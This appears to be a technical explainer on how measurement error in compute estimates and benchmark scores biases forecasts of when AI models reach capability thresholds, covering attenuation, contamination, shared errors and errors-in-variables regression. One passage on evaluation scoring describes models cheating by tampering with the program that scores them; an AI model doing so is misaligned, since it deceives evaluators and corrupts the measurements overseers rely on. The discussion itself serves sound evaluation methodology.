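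*Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* explains that recorded values vary more than true values under classical error and less under Berkson error.

*Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes an epidemiological study of radon, a radioactive gas, in which researchers assigned the average exposure for their area to people whose own exposure had not been measured. This produces pure Berkson error if the averages are exact and exposure varies by the same amount in every area. A compute analyst does something similar by assuming a typical utilisation for an undocumented training run, since the run's true utilisation will be somewhat higher or lower.

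Berkson error can also arise when a recorded value is a best guess rather than a group average. *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* (Hyslop and Imbens, 2001) considers recorded values that are optimal predictions of the true values, given what the person reporting them knows. The errors are then unrelated to the recorded values, so using those values as the input does not bias the slope.

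To make an optimal prediction, an analyst has to allow for the fact that extreme estimates are often extreme partly by mistake. If the raw estimates have classical error, the best linear prediction of a model's true log compute is

(1 − λ) × average log compute + λ × raw estimate.

In the invented example, an analyst whose raw calculation gives 10^27 FLOP should publish about 10^26.5, because publishing 10^27 would leave the error classical. Epoch AI's ImageGPT calculation includes no such adjustment. It multiplies the reported chip time by assumed values and records the product.

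The most speculative estimates are harder to classify. According to *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*, an ideal instrument with classical error would estimate each person's dose independently of anyone else in the study. Counting operations from published details comes close to this, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4 does not, because Epoch AI based it partly on how much compute similar models probably used. Such comparisons pull an estimate towards typical values, but the published figure does not show whether they pull it far enough.

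Compute data probably contain both classical and Berkson error, as some pollution data do. *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health* estimates that the error in its exposure figures for fine particles is 43% classical and 57% Berkson. To estimate the split for compute, a forecaster could collect models whose developers disclosed their compute after outsiders had estimated it, and regress the disclosed values on the earlier estimates on a log scale. A slope near 1 would suggest Berkson error, and a lower slope would suggest some classical error.

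Correcting for the wrong kind of error creates a new bias. Suppose the recorded compute figures in the invented example are the same, with a standard deviation of 1.17, but all of the error is Berkson. The fitted slope is then already correct at 10. A forecaster who assumes the error is classical calculates a λ of 0.73 and wrongly raises the slope to 13.7. The line now reaches the threshold at 10^26.8 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute actually needed.

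If the error variance is half classical and half Berkson, the fitted slope is 8.7, and the resulting forecast overestimates the required compute by a factor of about 2.5. The full classical correction raises the slope to 11.8, and the forecast then underestimates the compute by the same factor. A forecaster who does not know the split should report the crossing point both with and without the correction.

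Even well-made best guesses can give the wrong slope when some are more certain than others. Chen and colleagues studied regressions that use such guesses in place of noisy raw estimates, a common practice in research on how much individual teachers help their pupils. They found that the method is reliable only if the size of the error is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same true input, a condition researchers often overlook. AI data may well violate it, because compute is least certain for closed models, whose developers may also have better training methods. Chen and colleagues prefer applying the classical correction to the raw estimates, but a forecaster can do that only if those estimates and their error sizes are available.

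Taking the logarithm of an analyst's mean estimate of a model's FLOP overstates the expected log FLOP. If the analyst's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.61 orders of magnitude, the mean number of FLOP is about 2.7 times the median. An analyst who records means will therefore place Likely models 0.43 orders of magnitude too high, and Speculative models 0.96 too high. If the largest models are also the most speculative, this stretches the upper end of the compute axis and flattens the line.

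### Compute imputed from scores

Epoch AI says that analyses of the relationship between benchmarks and compute should exclude any compute figures imputed from benchmark scores, because imputation makes the error in compute depend on the score. If evaluators record too high a score for a model, its imputed compute will be too high as well. Epoch's database includes a field for the compute estimation method, which can be used to filter these figures out.

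Kelly gives the fitted slope when the two measurement errors are correlated. In the notation used here, it is

fitted slope = (b · var(x) + cov(u, e)) / (var(x) + var(u)).

If the covariance is zero, this reduces to λb. A positive covariance makes the slope steeper and a negative one makes it flatter. With imputed compute, u also depends on real scatter, because a model with unusually good training methods scores well and so appears to have used more compute than it did. The numerator must then also include cov(u, q).

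In the invented example, if the compute error has a correlation of 0.5 with the combined vertical error, q + e, the fitted slope is 8.1 instead of 7.3. If the correlation is −0.5, the slope is 6.5.

Pure imputation is the extreme case. Suppose an analyst imputes compute for a new group of models from their benchmark scores, using the flattened line in the invented example, which has a slope of 7.3. Each new model will lie exactly on that line, whatever compute it really used. A forecaster who fits a line to the new models will get a slope of 7.3 with no scatter, which looks like strong confirmation of a slope that is too low. If the analyst had used the true line, the forecaster would get a slope of 10, but the new models would still add no evidence, because the fit only repeats the analyst's assumption.

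Using different benchmarks for the imputation and the forecast can prevent a lucky score on one test from affecting both variables, but a model with better training methods will tend to do well on all the tests, so its imputed compute will still be too high. Mixed estimates, like the one for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, have the same problem to a lesser degree. The safest course is to leave them out too, or to re-estimate compute from the hardware evidence alone.

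A similar problem can arise even when the compute figures are perfect. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that a developer's choice of compute depends on the quality of its algorithms. If developers with better algorithms also use more compute, real scatter rises with true compute. With a correlation of 0.5 between them in the invented example, the slope would be 11.5 without measurement error and 8.4 with it. Correcting for attenuation would bring it back to 11.5, which is still above the 10 points that compute alone provides. The paper suggests using experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or data in which something unrelated to algorithm quality changed how much compute developers used.

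### When the uncorrected line is the right one

The uncorrected line gives the wrong effect of compute, but it can still predict scores correctly. In the invented example, suppose a new model from the same population has a recorded compute of 10^27 FLOP, with the same kind of error as the others. Models with that recorded figure average about 155 points, as the uncorrected line predicts. Applying the true line to the recorded figure as if it were exact gives 160, which is too high. The uncorrected slope is therefore the better choice for a forecaster who only wants to predict this model's score.

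This works only if the new compute figure is as noisy as the old ones. If the developer published an exact figure of 10^27 FLOP, the expected score would be 160.

The new model must also come from the same population as the original data. Most models in that data used far less than 10^27 FLOP, so a recorded 10^27 was probably an overestimate, and the uncorrected line's predictions reflect this. Suppose a few years later the average model really uses 10^27 FLOP. A recorded figure of 10^27 is then no more likely to be too high than too low, and the expected score is 160, but the uncorrected line would still predict 155.

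Threshold forecasts usually meet neither condition. They concern future models, which will typically use more compute than those in the data, and forecasters often take future compute from developers' plans or spending instead of from a database with the same errors. Forecasters also want to know how much compute a model would actually need to reach the threshold. They therefore need the slope against true compute, which requires correcting for the classical part of the error.

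## Error in the capability scores and what happens when models share it

Correcting the slope for compute error does not correct errors in the scores. Score errors that are independent across models do not bias the slope. But the models on a leaderboard answer the same questions, and evaluators usually run them with the same software and convert the results with the same formula. A flaw in any of these shifts many scores together, and a forecaster can't average it away by adding models.

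### How precise one score is

Suppose a test has n independent questions and a model has probability p of answering each one correctly. The standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the random error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). The logit has a slope of 1/(p(1 − p)) at that point, and multiplying by this slope gives

standard error of the logit = 1/√(n · p(1 − p)).

For a test of 100 questions, the two standard errors move in opposite directions as the model improves:

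| True share correct | Standard error in percentage points | Standard error on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A forecaster who fits a line to logits should therefore give less weight to scores near the ceiling, but how much less depends on the real scatter. If its standard deviation is 0.3 on the logit scale, a score of 95% should get a little under half the weight of a score of 50%. A forecaster who ignored the real scatter would give the 95% score only a fifth of the weight of the 50% score.

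Errors near the ceiling are also lopsided. If a model's true rate is 95%, three extra correct answers raise its logit by 0.95, but three fewer lower it by only 0.50. Over many repetitions, the recorded logit would average about 0.1 too high, whereas at 50% the upward and downward errors would cancel out. If the newest models cluster near the ceiling, this upward bias makes the fitted line slightly too steep.

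The usual way to turn a standard error into an error bar relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations is roughly normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper, argues that this works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but usually makes the error bars far too short on small, specialised ones. In the extreme case, a model answers all 100 questions correctly and the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true accuracy of 97% would also get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

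Repeating a test removes only part of the error in its score. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of a suite's 100 tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. With one attempt per task, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points. With eight attempts per task it is 4.1, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the suite contains. An analyst who treated the 800 attempts as 800 separate questions would report 1.8. If the threshold refers to a score on this exact suite, however, the choice of tasks adds no error, and the standard error with eight attempts per task is 1.1.

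Similar tasks cause the same problem as repeated attempts. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of related tasks. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

### What the analyst's choices add

Evaluators must also turn the raw results into a capability value, and there is more than one reasonable way to do this. In March 2026, METR refitted its time horizons using many different methods to see how much the choices mattered. It had just corrected a fitting mistake, a penalty on steep success curves that made every fitted curve too shallow. The error tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones.

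The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimate. METR's standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet models occasionally fail them. The curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which lengthens the estimated 50% horizon for a strong model. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

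METR tried eleven alternatives, including curves with thicker tails, a single slope for all models, and smoothing methods that assume no particular shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the fits by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The single slope predicted best, which is some reason to prefer it, but several other methods did about as well as the original, so the data do not identify one correct curve.

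A few tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon as much as the choice of curve does. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and a developer could have trained on them. When METR used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. On a trend that doubles every 131 days, those two values are about three months apart.

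Nearly all of the difference came from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one of them, Opus 4.6 always succeeded, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that the model is just good at this type of work and that the suite has too few tasks to keep one type from dominating. It considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction. Errors in the human completion times probably inflate the longest horizons further, and METR has estimated the size of this effect by simulation.

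Evaluators also have to decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators discard the 20 attempts that involved cheating. The highest and lowest scores differ by 0.8 on the logit scale, four times the standard error from sampling 100 tasks. A published score is hard to interpret unless the evaluators state which rule they used.

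### Errors that models have in common

A shared error can be written as an extra term s in the equation for the recorded score:

v = a + bx + q + e + s.

With exact compute figures, and q and e unrelated to compute, the fitted slope is then

fitted slope = b + cov(x, s)/var(x).

What matters for the slope is therefore whether the shared error changes with compute.

Suppose the scoring program in the invented example adds two points to every model's score. The covariance is zero, so the slope stays at 10, but the line moves up two points. It reaches 165 points at 10^27.3 FLOP instead of 10^27.5, because two points correspond to 0.2 orders of magnitude of compute. At recent rates of compute growth, the forecast is three to four months too early. With 100 models, the independent score errors would average out to about 0.2 points, but the shared error would still be two points.

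The shared error matters only if the threshold refers to true capability or to results that other evaluators will produce. If the threshold is a recorded score of 165 from the same program, the model that crosses it will also get the extra two points, so the forecast is right.

Contamination is more damaging. It occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers, so that the model scores higher than its ability warrants. Newer models, which tend to use more compute, may have had more chances to see the questions. Suppose contamination in the invented example leaves the average score unchanged, but its effect grows by one point with each order of magnitude of compute. The fitted slope is then 11 instead of 10, and the line reaches the threshold at about 10^27.3 FLOP.

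At this distance, contamination and the generous scoring program cause forecast errors of nearly the same size. If the threshold were twice as far away, the error from the scoring program would still be 0.2 orders of magnitude, but the error from contamination would double to about 0.45. Contamination that has little effect on next year's forecast can therefore cause a large error in a forecast for a distant threshold.

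Contamination can also offset part of the flattening caused by compute error. With the compute errors of the invented example, the fitted slope is 0.73 × 11, or 8.0, which is closer to the true slope than the 7.3 found without contamination. Correcting for compute error alone then raises the slope to 11, which is too steep. The correction is still worthwhile, because the uncorrected line would not reach the threshold until 10^28.1 FLOP, but it does not remove the error that comes from the scores.

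### Why more benchmarks help less than expected

An index averages over many benchmarks partly to cancel their separate errors. If a model's errors on k benchmarks each have standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

variance = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

When the benchmarks' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero and the variance is inversely proportional to the number of benchmarks. With correlated errors, k benchmarks carry only as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, ten benchmarks are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones. Using 41, the number Epoch AI's index combines, raises this only to 3.2, and no number of benchmarks could raise it above about 3.3.

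Such correlations can arise if a developer trains its model heavily on exam-style questions, which helps on every exam-style benchmark, or if leaked answers to several tests come from the same websites. Whether extra skill at exams counts as error depends on the threshold. It is real capability if the threshold concerns exam performance, but it makes the model look closer than it is to a threshold that concerns month-long software projects.

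Suppose the forecaster in the invented example obtained the score error of two points by averaging ten benchmarks and treating their errors as independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the score error is actually 3.8 points. The forecaster will mistake the excess error for real scatter and estimate the real scatter at 4.5 points instead of 3, so the forecast will allow too much for exceptional models.

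Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a capability scale to 4,605 scores for 782 models to track the price of AI services at constant quality. The residuals had a standard deviation of 0.45 on the logit scale. Question sampling alone would produce that much variation for a model that gets half the questions right on a 20-question test, so it explains only a small part of the variation on longer tests.

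The median standard error on Zhu's scale fell from 0.187 in the bottom fifth of models to 0.084 in the top fifth, mostly because laboratories and leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks. Zhu had expected the scale to be least precise for the best models, because they come close to the maximum on many tests. The gain from more benchmarks depends on how correlated their errors are. Increasing the number of benchmarks from 10 to 50 cuts the standard error by more than half if the errors are independent, but by only 8% if their correlation is 0.3. The real correlations are hard to estimate because different models are tested on different benchmarks, and Zhu found the resulting data too sparse to show whether the benchmarks measure one ability or several.

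### What happens when an analyst removes suspect benchmarks

Zhu used ten anchor benchmarks to put older and newer models on one scale. These benchmarks had enough scores from before and after July 2024 and still separated recent models. Zhu estimated the anchors' properties first, then held them fixed while estimating those of the other benchmarks. Any defect in the anchors therefore affects the whole scale. Developers had reported 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

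Zhu had planned to test for contamination by comparing models released before and after each benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten anchors were older than nearly every model in the data. Zhu also tested whether models of equal overall capability but different release years scored differently on an anchor. Zhu could run this test on nine anchors and found differences on six. These differences are consistent with contamination but do not prove it, because models from different years differ in more than their possible exposure to the benchmark in training.

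When Zhu removed the six flagged anchors and refitted the scale, the order of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation between the old and new scales was 0.998 across 496 models), but the spacing between models changed much more. Zhu measured the effect of the new spacing through the price gradient, which is how much the logarithm of a model's price rises with each standard deviation of capability. When the capability estimates were treated as exact, the median gradient fell from 1.00 to 0.48, and the estimated yearly fall in log price at constant quality dropped by 0.51, from 0.89 to 0.38. Under the treatment of measurement error that Zhu had chosen in advance, the yearly figure dropped by only 0.17, with an interval that included zero.

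Even when two scales rank the same model first, a forecaster therefore learns little about how far away the threshold is. For example, three models trained with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP might score 130, 140 and 150 points on one scale, and the line through those scores reaches 165 at 10^27.5 FLOP. If another scale puts them at 130, 140 and 146, the ranking is the same, but the fitted line rises only 8 points per tenfold increase in compute and reaches 165 at 10^28.3 FLOP. The ability that scores 165 on the first scale might score lower on the second, but no model in the data is capable enough to show what the equivalent score would be.

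Zhu's numbers do not carry over directly to compute. Capability was the input in the price regression but is the outcome in a threshold forecast, and error in an input can have quite different effects from error in an outcome. The audit also can't confirm that the suspect benchmarks are faulty, since Zhu used the same tests to choose which ones to remove. It still suggests a useful check, which is to refit the scale without those benchmarks and compare the crossing points, since a rank correlation alone would not have revealed the problem.

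### Including shared error in the fit

Ordinary least squares treats every model's vertical error as independent and equally large. Generalised least squares replaces that assumption with a covariance matrix Σ, a table with one row and one column per model. Each entry on the diagonal is the variance of that model's real scatter and score error combined. Each entry off the diagonal is the covariance between two models' errors, which is zero if they share nothing. If X is a table with a column of ones and a column of log compute, the estimates and their uncertainty are

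(a, b) = (XᵀΣ⁻¹X)⁻¹ XᵀΣ⁻¹v, with covariance (XᵀΣ⁻¹X)⁻¹.

Suppose a forecaster has 20 models from the invented example, with exact compute figures whose standard deviation is 1. The score error is still two points, but all the models now share half of its variance.

| Standard error of the fitted line | Score errors treated as independent | Half the error variance treated as common |
|---|---|---|
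| Slope, in points per order of magnitude | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Height at 10^25 FLOP, in points | 0.81 | 1.60 |

Allowing for the error that models share makes the slope slightly more certain, because shared error cannot tilt the line, but it makes the line's height about half as certain.

The forecaster can treat possible contamination in the same way. If contamination might add or subtract about one point per order of magnitude of compute, the forecaster multiplies two models' distances from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, and adds the product to the covariance between their errors. The standard error of the slope then rises from 0.74 to 1.24, and it would not fall below 1 even with thousands of models.

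In both cases, the fitted line stays where ordinary least squares put it and only the error bars change, because a shared error that looks exactly like a higher or steeper line can't be detected from the scores alone. The line does move if only some of the models share an error. For example, five versions of one developer's model may all benefit from the same leaked questions, and generalised least squares then gives the five less weight than five unrelated models.

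Filling in the matrix requires an estimate of every covariance. If the results for individual tasks are available, the forecaster can resample the tasks instead:

1. Draw a new set of tasks at random from the suite, with repetition allowed, and use that same set for every model.
2. Calculate each model's capability from the new set.
3. Fit the trend and record where it crosses the threshold.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and use the spread of the crossing points as the error bar.

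If a draw contains many easy tasks, every model scores higher in that repetition, so the shared error carries through to the crossing point. When tasks come in families, the forecaster should draw whole families first and then tasks within them.

METR resamples families, tasks and attempts in this way, but separately for each model. That is suitable for describing one model's horizon, but a forecaster who combined these intervals as if they were independent would treat the effect of an easy task suite as a separate error for each model. As in the table above, the height of the trend would then look too certain and its slope too uncertain. An interval for the trend needs draws shared across models, though even these can't account for types of work that the suite leaves out.

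Shared error also affects comparisons between two models. Under its earlier method, Epoch AI put Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 points, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The intervals overlap, but if the errors are normal and independent, there is about a 92% chance that o3 is more capable. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 97%, because an error that raises both scores equally does not change the gap between them. The two intervals alone are not enough to determine which probability is right.

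Epoch AI switched its ECI method to a Bayesian model in November 2026. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say that the new version has better justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows it using the data. The standard fit described in Epoch AI's *Methodology* produces 4,000 draws, each a complete set of plausible values for the AI models and the benchmarks. To compare two AI models, an analyst can count the draws in which one is ahead of the other. Each draw uses the same benchmark values for both models, so the comparison allows for the possibility that a benchmark is easier than it seems.

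The new index handles uncertainty about the benchmarks well, but it assumes that a model's errors on different benchmarks are independent, given the model's capability and the benchmarks' properties. It has no term for a single cause that inflates a model's scores on many benchmarks. If such shared errors are common, the published intervals are too narrow.

The two models that set the scale can introduce another shared error. Suppose lucky test results placed GPT-5 5% too far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since Epoch AI defines that gap as 20 points, every other model's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrinks by about 5%. Like the error from contamination, this error grows with distance, but it flattens the trend instead of steepening it.

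The beta distribution that Epoch AI uses for scores cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI moves these scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the choice of limit affects the index. Suppose a benchmark's noise has a standard deviation of ten percentage points for a model that is expected to score 50%. Taken alone, a perfect score fits best with an expected score of 98.8% if it is moved to 99.9%, and 97.4% if it is moved to 99%. On ARC-AGI's curve, those two expected scores are about four index points apart, or roughly a quarter of a year of frontier progress. A model's other scores would reduce the effect, but strong models often have several perfect scores on older tests.

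### Why record-setting models look too good

Even independent score errors can bias the line if the forecaster chooses models by their scores. Suppose five models in the invented example have the same true capability, and the forecaster keeps only the one with the highest recorded score. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the score error has a standard deviation of two points, the chosen model's score is therefore about 2.3 points too high on average.

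When the models also differ in true capability, part of the top scorer's lead over the trend is real. If true capability scatters around the trend by 3 points and score error is 2 points, the best recorded score among five models of equal compute is on average about 4.2 points above the trend. Of that lead, 2.9 points are true capability and 1.3 are score error, so subtracting all of it would overcorrect.

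If every record comes from the same number of competing models, luck raises the line through the record-setters without changing its slope. But the number of competitors may grow over time. Among 20 models of equal capability, the top scorer's result is 3.7 points too high, compared with 2.3 among five. If the field grew from five models to 20 while compute rose by one order of magnitude, the line would be 1.4 points per order of magnitude too steep. Record-setters would then appear to be improving faster than ordinary models even if nothing about their training had changed.

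This effect is smaller when the models share some of their error, because an easy test does not favour one model over another. If the score errors of the five equal models had a correlation of 0.8, the winner would look only about 1.0 point too good. The shared error would remain, but it would affect all five models alike.

Fitting all the models, including those that set no record, avoids the problem. A forecaster who needs to track the frontier can instead retest the record-setting models on new questions and use only the second score. The luck that helped a model set a record is unlikely to recur, and contamination will not carry over if the new questions are unpublished.

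## Fitting a straight line with errors in both variables

Ordinary least squares fits a line by minimizing the squared vertical distances between it and the points, which treats every compute figure as exact. Errors-in-variables regression allows for error in both compute and benchmark scores. Some of its methods need outside information about the size of the errors, while others rely instead on assumptions that AI data may not meet. The methods also differ in how they treat scatter that measurement error doesn't cause.

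### Why the data alone cannot fix the slope

In the invented example, a forecaster with unlimited data would find that recorded compute has a variance of 1.37, recorded scores have a variance of 113, and the two have a covariance of 10. Let T be the combined variance of real scatter and score error. The model then gives

var(w) = var(x) + var(u)

var(v) = b² · var(x) + T

cov(w, v) = b · var(x).

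These three equations contain four unknowns: b, var(x), var(u) and T. Gillard (2010), in *An Overview of Linear Structural Models in Errors in Variables Regression*, makes the same count and concludes that the analyst must assume something about the unknowns to solve for the slope. The average compute and average score add two equations but also two unknowns, the intercept and the mean of true compute. If the data are normal, their means, variances and covariance contain all the information in the data, so collecting more models does not remove the need for an assumption.

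The equations do set limits on the slope, because no variance can be negative. If the compute figures had no error, the true slope would be the ordinary fitted slope, cov(w, v)/var(w), or 7.3. If they have any error, the true slope is steeper than that. If T were zero, the slope would be var(v)/cov(w, v), or 11.3, which is also the slope obtained by regressing compute on score and solving the fitted line for score. If there is any real scatter or score error, the true slope is flatter than 11.3.

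| Slope | Compute error (standard deviation) | Real scatter and score error combined (standard deviation) | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 0 | 6.3 points | 10^28.4 FLOP |
| 8.0 | 0.35 | 5.7 points | 10^28.1 FLOP |
| 10.0 (true) | 0.61 | 3.6 points | 10^27.5 FLOP |
| 11.0 | 0.68 | 1.7 points | 10^27.3 FLOP |
| 11.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 10^27.2 FLOP |

If the data are normally distributed, every row of this table would produce the same distribution of points, yet the first and last crossing points differ by a factor of about 16. The limits are guaranteed to hold only if the errors are unrelated to true compute and to each other. In a small sample, the limits are also uncertain.

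Even rough outside information narrows the range. If the forecaster knows that the score error has a standard deviation of two points, T must be at least 4, so the slope can be at most 10.9. If the compute error is at least 0.5 orders of magnitude, the slope must be at least 8.9. Together, these bounds put the crossing point between 10^27.3 and 10^27.8 FLOP, a factor of just over three.

Carroll and Ruppert's (2002) course on measurement error lists repeated measurements and other datasets as sources for estimating the error variance. For compute, a forecaster could use models with two separate estimates, such as one from the architecture and one from the hardware. If the two errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the difference between the estimates is twice the error variance. Differences with a standard deviation of 0.86 orders of magnitude would imply an error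 standard deviation of 0.61 in each estimate. However, if both estimates rely on the same rumour about the length of the training run, they will share any error in it. Their difference won't reveal that shared error, so the forecaster will underestimate the error in each estimate.

#### Methods that try to avoid outside information

To get around this problem, Abraham Wald proposed splitting the points into a low half and a high half by recorded input and drawing a line through the averages of the two halves. Gillard reports a later proof that this method generally underestimates the slope. In the invented example it gives 7.3 again, because the models with overestimated compute fall disproportionately in the high half.

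Another approach uses an instrumental variable, which must be related to true compute but not to the error in recorded compute or to real scatter. The slope is then the variable's covariance with the score divided by its covariance with recorded compute. Release date is related to compute, since newer models use more of it, but newer models also tend to have better algorithms, so the estimated slope would include gains from those algorithms. Gillard notes that good instrumental variables are hard to find in practice.

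If true compute has a skewed distribution, a forecaster can use the skewness to estimate the slope without knowing the error sizes, provided the errors are not skewed. This takes a lot of data. In a simulation Gillard describes, estimators of this type performed badly with 25 observations, and the best of them worked well with 50. Few capability datasets are large enough for this method, and a forecaster would also have to defend the assumption that analysts' errors in estimating compute are symmetric.

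### The moment correction

The most direct method removes the error variance from the denominator of the ordinary slope:

corrected slope = cov(w, v) / (var(w) − var(u)).

In the invented example, the corrected slope is 10/(1.37 − 0.37), or 10. Dividing the ordinary slope by the reliability ratio, λ, gives the same result. The corrected line still passes through the point defined by the average recorded compute and the average recorded score, so it reaches 165 points at 10^27.5 FLOP.

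The method needs the variance of the compute error but not the amount of real scatter. If the forecaster also knows the score error, the real scatter follows from the same figures:

var(q) = var(v) − var(e) − corrected slope × cov(w, v).

This gives 113 − 4 − 100 = 9, so the real scatter has a standard deviation of three points, as it should.

*Linear Regression for Astronomical Data with Measurement Errors and Intrinsic Scatter* extends the correction to errors that differ from point to point and may be correlated within a point. The analyst subtracts the average error variance from the denominator and the average covariance between the two errors from the numerator. Astronomers call this estimator BCES, short for bivariate correlated errors and intrinsic scatter (*A Bayesian approach to linear regression in astronomy*, 2015).

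If the compute error in the invented example has a correlation of 0.5 with the combined vertical error, q + e, the recorded covariance rises from 10 to 11.1. Subtracting only the error variance then gives a slope of 11.1. Also subtracting the error covariance of 1.1 brings the slope back to 10. Forecasters rarely know this covariance, which is another reason to leave out compute figures imputed from scores.

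BCES also allows the size of an AI model's measurement errors to depend on its recorded values. This matters because the largest training runs often have the most uncertain compute estimates.

### Deming and orthogonal regression

Deming regression moves each point to the line in both directions at once. It divides the horizontal and vertical distances by the sizes of their errors, then chooses the line that minimises the total squared distance. The analyst needs only the ratio of the two error variances,

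δ = vertical error variance / compute error variance.

Writing W for var(w), V for var(v) and C for cov(w, v), the slope is

slope = [V − δW + √((V − δW)² + 4δC²)] / (2C).

The choice of δ determines where the slope falls between 7.3 and 11.3. If δ is zero, all the error is in compute and the formula gives the reversed slope of 11.3. As δ becomes extremely large, nearly all the error is in the benchmark scores and the result approaches the ordinary slope of 7.3.

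In the invented example, a forecaster might divide the variance of the score error, 4, by the variance of the compute error, 0.37, to get a ratio of 10.8. The fitted slope is then too steep, and by coincidence it is also 10.8. The true points do not lie exactly on the line, so the vertical variance must also include their scatter around it, which has variance 9. The total is 9 + 4 = 13, which raises the ratio to about 35 and gives a slope of 10.

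A fit that omits the real scatter around the line attributes most of the vertical spread to errors in the compute figures, so it corrects for more compute error than there is. *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models* (1996) argues that this mistake is common and typically leads to an overestimated slope. Analysts usually estimate the ratio of the measurement errors, often informally, and never assess the real scatter.

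With a slope of 10.8, the line reaches the threshold at 10^27.3 FLOP, so the forecast date is three to four months too early at recent rates of compute growth. The forecast error increases with the real scatter. If the real scatter were six points instead of three, a forecaster who used the same ratio of 10.8 would get a slope of 13.3. The line would reach the threshold at 10^26.9 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute needed, and the forecast would be roughly a year too early. Forecasters should expect substantial real scatter because developers differ considerably in how well they turn compute into capability.

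Treating all the scatter as measurement error therefore has the opposite effect to attenuation, because it puts the threshold too close.

#### Why the units matter

Orthogonal regression, the simplest form of total least squares, minimises the perpendicular distance from the points to the line. It is Deming regression with δ, the ratio of the error variances, set to 1. According to Gillard, Robert Adcock considered this case in the 1870s, and a year later Charles Kummell generalised it to any known ratio.

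Setting δ to 1 assumes that an error of one order of magnitude in compute is as common as an error of one point in capability. In the invented example, this gives a slope of 11.3, almost the same as the slope from the reversed regression. If the forecaster divides every capability value by ten before fitting, the same method gives a slope equivalent to 8.9 points per order of magnitude. The crossing point moves from 10^27.2 to 10^27.8 FLOP, although nothing about the models has changed. A forecaster could get any slope between 7.3 and 11.3 by choosing suitable units.

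Gillard points out that rescaling the data does not change the fitted line if the analyst also rescales δ, the ratio of the error variances. If δ stays at 1 whatever the units, the line depends on the choice of units. Software that offers "total least squares" may set δ to 1 by default, so a forecaster should check which ratio it uses.

Geometric mean regression avoids the dependence on units by multiplying the ordinary slope by the reversed slope and taking the square root. In the invented example, this gives 9.1. Fisheries researchers have used the method widely because it is easy and doesn't require knowing the sizes of the errors. However, it gives the right slope only if the ratio of the error variances equals the square of the true slope. In the example, the ratio is about 35 and the squared slope is 100, so the fitted line is too flat. A forecaster has no reason to expect the two quantities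 to match in real data, since the size of the errors has nothing to do with how compute affects capability.

### York's method for errors that differ by model

Deming regression assumes that the ratio δ is the same for every model, but compute databases mix well-documented models with speculative ones. R Documentation's *york* page describes a method, named after the geophysicist Derek York, that takes a separate uncertainty for each point's input and outcome, and a covariance between the two errors. For a given line, the method weights each squared vertical gap by dividing it by the variance expected at that point:

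Σ (v − a − bw)² / (var(e) + b² · var(u) − 2b · cov(u, e)).

The method finds the a and b that minimize this sum. The compute error term is multiplied by b² because an error of one order of magnitude in compute shifts a data point by b benchmark points relative to the line.

Suppose the invented example includes both Confident and Speculative compute figures, with standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.91. At a slope of 10, York's method gives a Confident model nearly seven times the weight of a Speculative one. If the formula allows for real scatter, the ratio falls to a little over four, because even a well-measured model can lie off the trend line.

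The formula has no term for real scatter. If all the models have the same error sizes and the errors are uncorrelated, it reduces to Deming regression and gives 10.8 in the invented example. A forecaster who knows the real scatter can account for it by adding var(q) to the denominator for every model.

A version of the function described on RDocumentation reports the mean square of weighted deviates (MSWD), which is the minimised sum divided by n − 2, where n is the number of points. An MSWD above 1 indicates that the points scatter more than the stated errors can explain.

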